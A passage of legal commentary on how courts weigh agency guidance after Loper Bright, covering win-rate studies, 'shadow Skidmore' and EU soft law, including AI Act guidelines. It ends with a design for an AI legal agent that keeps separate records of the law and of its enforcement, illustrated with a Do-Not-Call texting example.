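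The reply also misquotes Chief Justice Roberts as protecting earlier holdings that agency actions are "unlawful", when the word in the opinion is "lawful". Errors like this are a small risk of training a model on legal commentary.

### Why the win rates are hard to compare

Goodwin and Holm compare their 57% win rate for agencies with studies from the *Chevron* era that found rates above 70%. One of these, by Barnett and Walker in 2017, found win rates of 77.4% under *Chevron* and 56% under *Skidmore*. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 77% to 57% across 91 cases, but the change in doctrine isn't the only difference between the two groups of cases.

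The older figure leaves out disputes in which judges chose not to apply *Chevron*, and the new one has no matching exclusion. The mix of disputes has probably changed too. Challengers who would have given up under *Chevron* may now sue, and agencies may write more cautious rules. A new administration also took office in January 2025 and stopped defending some of its predecessor's rules. If those were the weakest rules, dropping them raised the government's win rate in the remaining cases.

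The choice of cases matters as much. In Craig's earlier count, agencies lost most direct challenges to new rules. The Justice Department, which represents the agencies, says appeals courts have mostly upheld the agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). Both can be true, because immigration orders and tax disputes differ from challenges to new regulations.

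Mulvey suggests the lower rate shows that *Chevron* encouraged agencies to exceed their powers. But agencies would also win less often if judges were now rejecting sound readings of the law. The figures alone can't distinguish these explanations, because doing so requires judging which readings were right.

### Health cases and unnamed *Skidmore*

A narrower study suggests that the ruling has changed less than many expected. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, by researchers at Yale Law School's Solomon Center, searched court opinions and filings from the year after the decision. Of more than 4,000 citations to *Loper Bright*, only a few hundred came from litigation involving a federal health agency. Most courts that cited it did so in passing or said it did not affect the result.

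There were exceptions. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule classifying tests as medical devices even when a single laboratory both develops and uses them. The agency argued that this was the best reading of the statute and did not rely on its own expertise, but a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in 2025 and the new administration did not appeal. The researchers think a court might well have upheld it under *Chevron*.

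They also describe a practice that one of them calls "shadow *Skidmore*". In several cases during its 2024 term, the Supreme Court interpreted the statute itself, then cited a longstanding agency view as a sign that its reading was right, without naming *Skidmore*. Mulvey describes the same cases as a search for the statute's original meaning, with old and consistent agency practice as useful evidence. Although they disagree about what to call the method, both accounts imply that an agency's view carries most weight when it dates from near the statute's enactment and has not changed. A program that searched opinions only for the word "Skidmore" would miss these cases.

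Lower courts vary more. In *Jazz Pharmaceuticals* (2025), the D.C. Circuit called the FDA's longstanding view of a drug statute persuasive "at most". In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals*, also in 2025, a trial judge in Washington discussed the agency's approach to generic drugs at length and treated it as a proper source of guidance. The Ninth Circuit has applied *Skidmore* so generously that some observers accused it of reviving *Chevron*, while the Fifth Circuit has questioned whether *Skidmore* still has any value, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End*. The same FDA letter could therefore deserve more weight in a forecast for California than for Texas.

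### A duty to consider soft law in the European Union

Recommendations are not binding under the EU's treaties, but national judges may not ignore them. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a worker in Belgium wanted the authorities to recognize a hand condition as an occupational disease, and European Commission recommendations on such diseases were relevant to the claim. The EU's Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave the worker no enforceable rights, but that national courts must consider recommendations, especially when they supplement binding EU law or help to interpret national measures that implement them.

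A US judge may decide that an agency's view adds nothing and leave it out of the opinion, but a European judge must consider a relevant recommendation before rejecting it. A system that advises on EU law should therefore report such a recommendation even when the court is likely to reject it.

The EU's AI Act, a binding regulation from 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act gives no such number for what counts as a general-purpose model. Commission guidelines from July 2025, which are soft law, suggest 10²³ operations as an indication for models that can generate language, images or video. A developer just below 10²³ can't treat that figure as a legal exemption, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But EU courts have held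 in competition cases that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines, so the developer has an argument if the Commission departs from them without a good reason.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, also published in July 2025, is voluntary, so declining to sign it is not itself a violation. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet the Act's duties until official technical standards are available. Those that don't sign must show compliance in another way. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Following the code is therefore good evidence of compliance, though not a guarantee.

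### Two records for each piece of guidance

A system can treat guidance as evidence of both what the law is and how officials will enforce it. An agency's view may be weak evidence of the law but excellent evidence of enforcement. For example, the labor board's broad view of what employers owe is a poor guide to the law in Texas after *Hiran* but a good guide to what the board will order.

Suppose a store in Illinois asks its AI agent to text advertisements to people who have never dealt with the store. Some of their numbers are on the National Do-Not-Call Registry.

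| Source | What the law is | How it may be enforced |
|---|---|---|
| FCC rule extending the registry to text messages | Still in force; *Steidinger* did not set it aside | The FCC can still act against violations |
| *Steidinger* (Seventh Circuit) | Recipients cannot sue over texts under the "telephone call" provision | Private suits under that provision should fail in Illinois |
| District court rulings in other circuits | Divided | Recipients may win up to $1,500 per violation |
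| State telemarketing laws | Many may cover texts | Depends on the state |

An agent that stored only "no liability for texts" would message the registered numbers. An agent with both records would leave them out, because *Steidinger* limited who can sue but did not make the texts lawful.

An agent should use only the first record to decide whether an action is likely enough to be legal. If an agency announces that it will stop enforcing a regulation, the regulation still applies until the agency repeals it or a court sets it aside, and a later administration may enforce it again. The agent should use the second record when it compares costs and when it advises its user. If the agency's view is stricter than the law probably requires, the user may still want to comply to avoid a dispute, and the agent should explain that following the stricter view is a choice.

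Guidance can also be double-counted, as can a decision that merely adopts another court's reasoning. If a circuit accepted an agency's interpretation mainly out of respect for the agency, the agent should give the guidance itself little additional weight.
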